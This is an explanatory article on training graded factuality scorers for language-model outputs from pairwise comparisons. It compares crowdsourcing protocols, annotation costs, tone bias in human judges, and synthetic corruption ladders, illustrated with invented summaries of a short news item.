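# Training a graded factuality scorer from pairwise comparisons when no absolute scores exist

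## What a graded factuality scorer is, and why absolute scores are often missing

A factuality scorer is a model that takes a text and returns a number that should rise as the text gets more accurate. Developers of language models use these numbers to compare systems, to pick the best of several drafts and to reward a model during training. The scorer can be written as a function $f(x, y)$, where $y$ is the text under test and $x$ is the question it answers or the document it summarises. A score is graded if it has more than two meaningful levels, so that a text with one error and a text with five get different numbers.

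The obvious way to train a scorer is on texts that people have already rated, say from 1 to 5. A rating of one text on its own is an absolute label. For factuality such labels are scarce, and developers can turn instead to comparisons: judgements that one of two texts is more accurate than the other. Take this short source text:

> On 12 March the town council of Aldery voted to close the Mill Lane bridge. An engineer, Ana Ruiz, had found cracks in two of its supports.

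and four summaries of it:

- A: Aldery's council voted on 12 March to close the Mill Lane bridge after engineer Ana Ruiz found cracks in it.
- B: Aldery's council voted on 21 March to close the Mill Lane bridge after engineer Ana Ruiz found cracks in it.
- C: Aldery's council voted on 21 March to close the Mill Lane bridge after engineer Ana Silva found cracks in it.
- D: Aldery's council voted on 12 March to keep the Mill Lane bridge open after engineer Ana Ruiz found cracks in it.

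Almost any reader with the source at hand will say that A is more accurate than C, but few could justify giving C 2.5 out of 5. To arrive at 2.5, a rater has to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong date, how many for a wrong name, and how bad a text must be to earn a 1. The summary gives no basis for any of these decisions. Comparing B with C doesn't require them either, because C contains B's error plus another one and is therefore worse however heavily each error is weighted.

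C and D are harder to compare. C has two errors and D has only one, but D's error reverses the news, and a reader who trusted D might drive onto a cracked bridge. A judge who counts errors would prefer D, while one who weighs their severity would prefer C. Both are coherent notions of factuality, and a scorer will learn whichever one the judges applied, or an inconsistent mix if nobody told them which to use.

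### Accurate according to what

Factuality is the degree to which the claims in a text are true, judged against some reference, such as a given source. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes checking a summary against its source from fact-checking, because the source itself may be wrong. If the Aldery council really voted on 13 March and the article got the date wrong, Summary A would match the article perfectly but give the wrong date. Conversely, a true detail from elsewhere, such as the bridge's age, would count against a summary under *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which treats a claim as an error if the document gives no way to verify it.

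The other standard is the world, which in practice means some body of evidence that people trust. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) explicitly defines accuracy relative to a chosen knowledge source, and uses Wikipedia. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark of claims from language models' answers. The right answers to 46% of its questions can change over time, so every label carries a date.

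Evidence makes a large difference to an automatic judge. On that benchmark OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.55 with no evidence in the prompt and 0.77 with the deciding passage supplied. (Macro-F1 averages performance over the possible labels, here "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information"; the maximum is 1.)

### Verdicts, orders and scales

A yes/no verdict puts text A on one side and texts B, C and D together on the other. An order ranks the texts, A above B above C, but doesn't specify how far apart they are. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order, so 4, 3, 2 and 100, 99, 3 give the same ranking. If the distances between scores are also meaningful, a score $f$ can only be changed to $af + b$ with $a > 0$, because only changes of this form preserve the relative sizes of the gaps.

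The difference matters when scores are averaged. Suppose one system writes two summaries like B, and another writes one like A and one like C. If A, B and C score 4, 3 and 2, both systems average 3. If they score 10, 3 and 2, the second system is ahead, 6 to 3. If they score 4, 3.9 and 0, the first is ahead, 3.9 to 2. All three sets of scores agree with every possible comparison among A, B and C, so the order alone doesn't determine which system is better on average or whether B is good enough to publish.

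### Why absolute labels are scarce

Rating the accuracy of a text responsibly requires checking its claims, which is slow and expensive. Niwa and colleagues had three annotators each judge 1,952 claims against up to ten web pages per claim. This took 294 hours in total, or nine minutes and about $7.50 per claim for the three annotators combined. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, so fully checking one cost roughly $85. Min and colleagues paid only $4 per text, even though their texts averaged 26 to 41 facts depending on the model that wrote them. But those texts were biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and Wikipedia was the only reference.

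Expert labels cost more but don't always settle whether a claim is correct. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts needed about six minutes per fact, and their agreement ranged from 64% to 86% depending on the task and on whether they had already discussed their disagreements. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists judged claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields and matched the reference answers only 60.8% of the time. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so a typical claim is presumably easier, but the result still suggests that a single pass of expert labeling is unreliable.

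Crowd workers did no better in an experiment by Kryściński and colleagues. They took an average of 225 seconds to check one summary sentence against its article, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When raters give a single overall rating instead of judging each claim, they use the scale differently from one another. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked five crowd workers how much information an answer left out (a question about completeness, not factuality). Some workers identified the same missing information but disagreed on whether it was "minor" or "major". The labels were also unevenly spaced, so coding the four of them as 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have misstated the distances between them. When GPT-4 placed the workers' labels and explanations on a 100-point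 scale under a fixed rubric, "missing minor" averaged 79 and "missing major" 51, with "complete" fixed at 100 and "missing all" at 0.

The existing collections are therefore small. The benchmark by Niwa and colleagues covers 170 answers, and they list two comparable ones, one with 678 claims and the other with 532 text segments. In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested their method on five datasets, but only one had human labels, for 157 biographies. Sets of this size are large enough to test a scorer but provide little data for training one. The same shortage of human ratings affected PrefScore, a metric of summary quality.

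### Counting supported claims

One way round the missing ratings is to split a text into claims and report the share that hold up. FActScore, the metric of Min and colleagues, breaks a text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

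The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Min and colleagues wanted a finer measure than a verdict because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. Their graded score requires no ratings and shows where each error is.

It rests on assumptions, which Min and colleagues list: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact weighs the same, and the source does not conflict or overlap with itself. Later work has loosened the last of these. Marinescu and colleagues compute the probability of each claim from all the retrieved passages jointly, contradictions between passages included. Equal weight is more stubborn. Split the Aldery summaries into four claims each (the date of the vote, what the council decided, that an engineer found cracks, and her name)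 and the scores come out like this:

| Summary | Errors | Share of claims supported | Yes/no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 4/4 | accurate |
| B | date | 3/4 | inaccurate |
| C | date, name | 2/4 | inaccurate |
| D | main claim reversed | 3/4 | inaccurate |

D ties with B and beats C. In longer texts, reversing a main claim has little effect on the score. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in long answers and leave the rest alone. On questions with one right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they counted only the claims that a model had marked as vital, the score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Counting only vital claims helped much less on open-ended questions, where it is unclear which facts are vital, and the score fell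 from 82.7% to 75.4%.

The natural next step is to weight every claim, but someone has to supply the weights. D scores below C exactly when the main claim weighs more than the date and the name together. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the main claim ranked first and the name last. If the date ranks third, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.6, but if the date ranks second, both score 0.6. Wanner and colleagues tried weights like these, which fall linearly with rank, but judged the assumption too strong for most cases and left open where the weights should come from.

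Claim-splitting also takes a lot of computation. VeriScore, a pipeline of this kind that searches the web for evidence, makes about 60 model and search calls and takes around 100 seconds for a typical answer with 23 claims, according to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). *VeriFastScore* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and check claims in one pass. The model ran 6.6 times faster overall, and its scores for single answers correlated at 0.80 with those of the full pipeline. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) instead ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. With enough hardware, waiting time is therefore no longer much of an objection, though running the steps in parallel does not by itself reduce the number of calls.

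The share of supported claims also gives a perfect score of 1 to a text whose only claim is supported. A common correction, F1@K, combines the share $P$ with a recall term $R_K = \min(S/K, 1)$ into $2PR_K/(P + R_K)$. Here $S$ is the number of supported claims, and $K$, which someone has to choose, is the number needed for full recall.

### Training on true and false

The other established approach is a classifier that outputs a verdict, and its training labels are easy to manufacture. Kryściński and colleagues produced about a million examples by taking sentences from news articles and swapping names, numbers and pronouns or inserting negations. Their classifier reached 74% accuracy on real summaries, with both classes counted equally. The same model trained on existing data for two related tasks reached about 52%, barely above chance.

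Such classifiers have since become good and very cheap to run. *MiniCheck* (2024) matched GPT-4's accuracy with 770 million parameters at 1/400 of the cost. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model from Si and colleagues, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 (out of 100) over 12 tasks, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Running 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

FaithLens outputs only "faithful" or "hallucinated", plus an explanation. Many classifiers compute a probability before choosing a label, but this is the probability that the text contains no error, and it doesn't measure how serious the errors are. B, C and D are all labelled "false", so training pushes the probability for each of them towards 0, and any order that remains among them is incidental. At best, the probability ranks correct texts above incorrect ones, and the classifier of Kryściński and colleagues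 got even that order wrong for 30% of sentence pairs.

### When comparisons are worth using

A classifier is the better tool for deciding whether to publish or block a text. Claim-splitting is better when a reader needs to see which claim failed, and evaluators can also give reasons for their labels. The evaluator trained in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes a critique along with its claim-level scores. Claim-splitting suits biographies and similar texts, which contain many separate facts of roughly equal weight and can be checked against a reference work that covers them.

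Pairwise comparisons are worth collecting when some errors are more serious than others and nobody can quantify how serious each one is, but people can still tell which of two texts is worse. They also suit jobs that need to produce a single score many thousands of times with little compute. Comparisons directly produce a ranking, which reflects whatever policy the judges had on cases like C against D.

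The methods can also be combined. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, scored them with VeriScore, and kept the pair with the widest gap in the share of supported claims, provided the gap was large enough and the answers were similar in length. This produces comparisons without human judges, but it still weights every claim equally, so on the Aldery summaries it would teach a scorer to prefer D to C.

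A developer who learns from comparisons first has to collect them from people or construct them. The developer then trains the scorer with a pairwise ranking loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the two texts in a comparison. Before turning the learned order into grades, the developer has to ask under what conditions it matches true accuracy, because grades built on a wrong order are worthless. The last step is to test the scorer on texts from outside its training data.

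## Asking people which output is more accurate: what it saves and what it does not

A person who rates a text for accuracy has to check which of its claims are true and then turn the findings into a score. Asking which of two texts is more accurate removes the second step but still requires most of the checking, which accounts for most of the cost of factuality annotation.

Comparing two texts saves some checking when they overlap. To choose between Summaries A and B of the Aldery article, a judge only has to look up the date of the vote, because the summaries agree on everything else. But drafts that a language model samples independently may make quite different claims, and then the judge has to check both in full.

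### Rating summaries against picking the best and the worst

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge factuality more reliably when they compare summaries than when they rate them. The study used 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and summaries of each article from four models. Some crowd workers rated each summary's consistency with its article from 1 to 5. Others used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least consistent of the four summaries of an article. Three workers judged each summary under each method.

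The researchers also tried a variant of each method. One used a ten-point rating scale. In the other, workers picked the best and worst summaries, then graded the gap between them on a three-point scale.

| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Best-worst choice | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
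| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst choice with graded gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on individual summaries. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Split-half reliability measures how consistent the models' scores are. The researchers divided the judgements into two groups and correlated the models' scores from one group with their scores from the other.

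Best-worst choices were clearly more reliable than ratings on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, their alpha was slightly higher and their split-half reliability slightly lower. The CNN/DailyMail result is probably due to how close the summaries were. The four models' average ratings there lay between 3.86 and 4.02, and many summaries got a 4 or a 5. When nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, $D_e$ is small, so a few one-point disagreements can bring alpha down to about zero. Best-worst choices can't cluster this way, because annotators must pick a best and a worst summary for every article.

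On XSum, the average ratings ran from 2.79 to 3.43, with one model well below the other three. Raters could see differences of that size without having to choose between outputs. One model that everybody rates low is enough to raise a correlation over four models. Workers also used the scale more similarly on XSum, where two workers' rating ranges overlapped by 88%, compared with 67% on CNN/DailyMail.

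When Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers to repeat their judgements a week later, the workers' ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. The gap between the best and worst models on CNN/DailyMail was only 0.16. Averaging each model's 300 ratings cancels much of this noise, but a scorer learns from individual texts, which have only three ratings each.

All of these figures measure agreement, and workers can agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The study had no expert answers to compare with. If all four summaries of an article are accurate, a worker still has to name a worst one, and three workers may choose the same summary because it reads clumsily. This is a real worry because workers spent only about four minutes per article, or 20 minutes on a block of five articles and 20 summaries. Crowd workers for Kryściński and colleagues needed 225 seconds to check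 a single sentence, and four CNN/DailyMail summaries have about twelve sentences in total.

Choosing didn't save any money either, though it gave more reliable results. Tang and colleagues paid $5 per block under both methods, so with 20 blocks and three workers per block, each method cost $300 per news collection. That bought either 1,200 ratings at 25 cents each or 300 best-worst choices at $1 each. A best-worst choice among four texts settles the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but the two middle texts, so the choices yielded 1,500 ordered pairs at 20 cents each.

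Han, Yu and colleagues (*Baby Bear*, 2024) are less keen on best-worst scaling for large collections. They cite an estimate that it takes about 4.5 times as long as picking a category, and they found that a slider gave similar results far more efficiently. In their main task, judging how positive a product review was, the mean of ten slider ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewer's star rating. Sliders will probably do worse on factuality, which is harder to judge than the mood of a review. The workers of Wadhwa and colleagues could see the same omission and still disagree about whether it was "minor" or "major".

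A developer who already has ratings can turn them into comparisons. Han and colleagues converted slider ratings of chatbot replies into ordered pairs and trained models on the pairs. Pairs from the same conversation gave better results than pairs drawn from the whole collection in all four ways they split the data.

### Time and error per answer

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested pairwise comparison against scoring on seven tasks, with 100 crowd workers per task. Each worker got one of two versions at random, either typing in a number for every item or picking the item with the higher number from each pair. To make the results comparable, the researchers turned the scores into orderings and counted how many were wrong. The table gives their revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues,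 2015).

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
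| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing was faster on every task and had lower error on six of the seven.

Counting misspelled words is the task most like counting factual errors, because the worker has to read a text, find the errors and count them. Among the tasks with right answers, it is also the one where comparing improved accuracy least. Workers who compared two paragraphs picked the wrong one 40% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The 2014 paper reported more favorable results for comparing, probably because its table mixed up two entries. It gave an error rate of 40% against 46% for scoring, and a time of 144 seconds against 525, but 144 seconds is the revised time for scoring distances between cities.

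The times are for a whole task, and each comparison covers two items. The 2014 version of the spelling task had eight paragraphs, so scoring took about 66 seconds per paragraph. Shah and colleagues don't give the number of pairs. If each paragraph appeared once, there were four pairs and a comparison took 79 seconds, longer than a score. But there may have been more pairs, because the researchers later used these answers to estimate a quality for every paragraph, which only works if the pairs link all the paragraphs. If every worker saw the same pairs, linking eight paragraphs takes at least seven pairs, so a comparison took 45 seconds or less. Either way, the time saved per answer is modest at best, and each answer gives less information than a score.

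With about 50 workers per version and four to seven answers per worker, the error rates have a standard error of roughly three percentage points. A two-point gap is therefore no evidence that comparing was more accurate.

### One bit per answer

A comparison can carry at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry more than six. Comparing is therefore better than scoring only if it is less noisy, and in Theorem 1 Shah and colleagues try to quantify how much less noisy it must be.

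Suppose there are $d$ texts with true qualities $w_1, \dots, w_d$ between $-B$ and $B$. A judge who scores text $j$ reports $w_j$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A judge who compares $j$ with $k$ reports the sign of $w_j - w_k$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The developer can afford $n$ answers and spreads them evenly over the texts or over the pairs. Let $R$ be the expected squared error per text that the best possible estimator has in its worst case. For large enough $n$,

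$$R_{\text{score}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; R_{\text{compare}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Because $d/n$ appears everywhere and cancels, a bigger budget doesn't change whether to compare or to score. That choice depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

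The constants are much less useful. Comparing is guaranteed to have lower error if $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$. Since $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4, this requires $\sigma_c$ to be at least nine times $\sigma_o$, or about 100 times when $B = \sigma_o$. Scoring is guaranteed to have lower error only if $\sigma_o$ is at least 70 times $\sigma_c$. Every realistic case falls between these thresholds, and Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work in the 2015 version. The experiments don't locate it either. Subtracting one score from another gives a difference with noise $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, so a lower error for direct comparisons implies only that $\sigma_o < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, as the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, points out.

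The pooled answers are more informative. The researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and used their answers to estimate the number of spelling mistakes in each paragraph, up to a scale factor. The squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring, but comparing put more pairs of paragraphs in the right order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.277 for comparing and 0.129 for scoring. Leaving ties aside, comparing ordered 64% of pairs correctly and scoring 56%. A developer who mainly needs an order has some reason to prefer comparisons, even on this unfavourable task.

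### What 1,000 prompts cost

With 1,000 prompts and four outputs per prompt, rating every output takes 4,000 ratings. Comparing every pair of outputs for the same prompt takes six comparisons per prompt, or 6,000 in total. Splitting each prompt's outputs into two disjoint pairs takes only 2,000 comparisons. Disjoint pairs therefore require half as many judgments as ratings, but these counts don't include the work of checking the outputs for accuracy.

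Suppose checking one output costs $4, which is what Min and colleagues paid per biography. Suppose each decision after that takes 30 seconds at $15 an hour, or 12.5 cents, and a best-worst choice counts as two decisions.

| Design | Judgements | Outputs to check | Checking | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4,000 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $500 | $16,500 |
| Disjoint pairs | 2,000 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $250 | $16,250 |
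| Best-worst choices | 1,000 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $250 | $16,250 |
| All pairs, one judge per prompt | 6,000 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $750 | $16,750 |
| All pairs, new judge for each pair | 6,000 | 12,000 | $48,000 | $750 | $48,750 |

Disjoint pairs cost 1.5% less than ratings. The 30 seconds to decide on a rating is a guess, but even at two minutes, the cost of ratings would only rise to $18,000. Giving each pair to a new judge nearly triples the cost, because judges then check every output three separate times.

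Once somebody has paid for the checking, further comparisons are almost free. A judge who has gone through all four outputs can supply all six comparisons for $500 more than two disjoint pairs would cost in total, or five of the six with a best-worst choice for nothing extra. The drawback is that these comparisons share their mistakes: if the judge misreads the article, several of them go wrong together. Some money should therefore go to second judges. (How many comparisons a consistent order needs is a separate matter.)

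Comparisons become very cheap only if judges skip the fact-checking. The cost of disjoint pairs then falls to $250, but the judges have to rely on how the texts sound.

### Confident text passes for accurate text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much an answer's tone affects people's judgments of its accuracy. They had language models write answers in an ordinary, cautious or authoritative style. Crowd workers, told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

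| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers missed most of the errors and got the order of the styles backwards, finding the most errors in the style that had the fewest. A scorer trained on comparisons with this bias would give higher scores to answers in the authoritative style, and adding more comparisons of the same kind would reinforce the bias.

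These results call for some caution because the workers marked errors in each answer instead of choosing between answers. The bias in direct comparisons could be larger or smaller. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they did the expert checks. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, which explains part of the fall in real errors but not why workers thought the authoritative answers were the best.

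Ordinary quality control won't catch this, because it checks whether workers are paying attention, not whether they verify claims. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, and workers marked these down more than 97% of the time. So the workers were paying attention, but they weren't verifying much. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although changing the question doesn't make a statement false.

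More recent work finds the same weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for mistakes in chains of reasoning, and a confident tone lowered their log-odds of detecting a mistake by 0.49. At that rate, someone who would have caught half of the mistakes would catch 38%. People's stated trust and agreement didn't change, so asking judges whether they feel swayed is unlikely to help. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who judged annotations sentence by sentence agreed with an AI's about as often as with a human's. When asked which they preferred overall, 44% chose the AI's and 23% chose the human's. The researchers attributed this preference to style and structure.

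*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which draws together a series of crowdsourcing studies on misinformation, however, reports that non-experts' verdicts often match those of professional fact-checkers. These workers searched for evidence, consulted several sources and wrote justifications, and better justifications went with more accurate verdicts. Requiring people to look things up seems to matter a great deal.

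### Setting up the collection

Shah and colleagues recommend first running a small pilot that collects both scores and comparisons on items with known answers, to see which is less noisy. For factuality, a developer can make such pairs by having experts check some outputs, or by inserting an error into a verified text. Some pairs should put a hedged true version next to an assertive false one, to measure directly how much tone sways raters. With 100 independent answers, an observed accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8.5 points, which is small enough to tell a good set-up from a bad one but too large to choose between two good ones.

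Judges then need instructions that say whether the number of errors or their severity decides cases like Summary C against Summary D. For a severity-based policy, the instructions could read:

> Look up every claim on which the two summaries differ, and mark the sentence in the article that settles it. Then choose the summary that would leave a reader less misinformed. One serious error outweighs several small ones. For example, reversing the council's decision is worse than getting a date and a name wrong. Ignore style, tone and anything a summary leaves out. If the two are equally accurate, choose "tie". If the article doesn't settle the matter, choose "cannot judge".

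Under the other policy, judges count the false claims, and the longer sentence about seriousness is removed. Ignoring omissions favours short texts under both policies, because a text that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Pairing outputs of similar length reduces this bias.

Asking judges to mark a sentence forces them to open the evidence. It also takes time, so the pay has to reflect that. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence per pair for error checking and 30 pence for an overall score. If the evidence includes an AI assistant, judges need feedback on how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When they were shown the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the right assistant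 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Without it, they followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. An easy way to give judges this feedback is to include some pairs with known answers and show the correct answer after each one.

A dataset for training a factuality scorer should let annotators record ties, because a forced choice between two equally accurate texts reflects something else, such as fluency. However, Tang and colleagues suspect that best-worst scaling did well on closely matched summaries because workers had to choose. Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could answer "tie" or "cannot judge", and they saw a reference answer but no model names. Their instructions put correctness first and used length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. That tie-breaking rule suits a study of general quality,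 but in a factuality dataset it would make the labels reflect style when the texts are equally accurate.

It also helps to ask how large the difference is. Doing so raised alpha on CNN/DailyMail from 0.16 to 0.29. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of general preferences, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. "Slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers used only "much better" ones to test models.

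Showing judges the same pair twice, with the texts in swapped positions, gives a rough idea of how noisy the judges are. If a judge picks the right text with probability $p$, independently each time and without ties, they will choose the same text both times with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% then corresponds to $p = 0.8$. The independence assumption fails when tone sways the judges. A judge who always prefers the more confident text will give the same answer every time and look perfectly reliable, and only pairs with known answers will expose the mistake.

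## Making comparisons without human judges

A developer can avoid paying human fact-checkers by deliberately inserting errors, so nobody has to look for them, or by having automatic checkers choose between a language model's real outputs.

### The corruption ladder

A corruption ladder starts with a text that somebody trusts, such as Summary A of the Aldery article. The developer changes one fact in it, then changes a second fact in the result, and so on. Summaries B (wrong date) and C (wrong date and wrong engineer) fit this pattern. Reversing the council's decision as well gives a fourth version:

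> E: Aldery's council voted on 21 March to keep the Mill Lane bridge open after engineer Ana Silva found cracks in it.

Every version keeps the errors of the versions before it, so the earlier version in any pair is the better one. Four versions give six pairs: A beats B, C and E; B beats C and E; and C beats E. In general, $k$ versions give $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The ladder in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) has five levels, enough for ten pairs per text.

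As with B and C, these labels are correct however heavily each error is weighted. They stay correct even if A contains an unnoticed error, as long as each edit replaces something true.

However, the ladder can't show whether C or D is better. D contains only the reversed decision, so it is better than E, but neither C nor D contains all of the other's errors. A scorer trained only on ladders will still score one of them higher, and the developer can't control which.

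Edits can also interfere with one another. Negating a claim twice makes it true again, and changing an already incorrect date from 21 March to 22 March replaces an error without adding one. The editing program should therefore not change the same words twice.

### PrefScore: a metric trained on damaged summaries

In *PrefScore*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained their metric this way because the available rated collections had only about 100 samples each. They took human-written reference summaries of news articles, legislative bills, scientific papers and patents, and trained a separate model on each kind of text.

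A program made three versions of each reference summary, each more damaged than the last. At each step, it randomly chose to delete a sentence, replace a sentence with one from another summary, delete words, or shuffle words or sentences. It changed only words that earlier steps had left alone. A BERT model (an early, small language model) took the document and a summary as input and produced a score. The training loss, based on the Bradley-Terry model, pushed the better summary's score up relative to the worse one's.

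Luo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of machine-written summaries from three news collections. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric ranks summaries exactly as the raters did and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. SUPERT, BLANC, SummaQA and LS_Score are earlier metrics that also work without a reference summary. The table shows the better of two SummaQA variants.

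| Human rating | PrefScore, trained on news | PrefScore, trained on other texts | SUPERT | BLANC | SummaQA | LS_Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC2010: content | 0.59 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.30 | – |
| TAC2010: fluency | 0.43 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | – |
| TAC2010: overall | 0.55 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.29 | – |
| Newsroom: coherence | 0.65 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
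| Newsroom: informativeness | 0.75 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Newsroom: fluency | 0.61 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Newsroom: relevance | 0.66 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RealSumm: content, abstractive systems | 0.38 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | – |
| RealSumm: content, extractive systems | 0.11 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | – |

The version trained on news beat every baseline on every rating, although its lead on RealSumm's extractive summaries (those that copy sentences from the article) was negligible. Metrics that compare a summary with a human-written reference still did much better on RealSumm. For example, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, reached 0.63 on the abstractive summaries.

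Training on bills, papers or patents lowered performance on content in TAC2010 by up to 0.17 but didn't hurt coherence or fluency in Newsroom. What the model learned about content seems to transfer less well than what it learned about language. Factuality is a matter of content, so a developer should build ladders from the kind of text the scorer will evaluate.

None of these ratings measures factuality, and most of the edits don't affect it. Deleting the word "engineer" from Summary A, or a whole sentence from a longer summary, introduces no false claim. Shuffling the words makes a summary hard to read but adds no new claims. Only the replacement sentences add claims that the source doesn't support, and these are easy to spot because they come from a summary of something else. A factuality scorer trained on such edits would give low scores to clumsy but true text. Luo and colleagues call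 their edits "rough and simple" and suggest imitating the mistakes that real summarisers make.

Their loss also uses only half of the available pairs. As written, it compares the original with each damaged version but never compares two damaged versions. A yes/no classifier that gave every original a 1 and every damaged version a 0 would get all three pairs right. The scorer will probably still learn some order among the damaged versions, because heavier damage is easier to recognise. But a developer who wants one error and three errors to get different scores should also train on B against C, B against E and C against E.

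### Edits that change only the facts

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues built tests for language models by falsifying sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and expert answers (*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, 2023). Their requirements also suit ladders. The new sentence has to be false, grammatical, consistent with itself and only a few words different from the original. Consistency matters because if a text says that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, a scorer can find the error without looking at the source.

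Suitable edits for a ladder include:

| Edit | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | engineer Ana Ruiz | engineer Ana Silva |
| Number | cracks in two supports | cracks in three supports |
| Date | on 12 March | on 21 March |
| Negation | voted to close the bridge | voted not to close the bridge |
| Relation | voted after Ruiz found cracks | voted before Ruiz found cracks |

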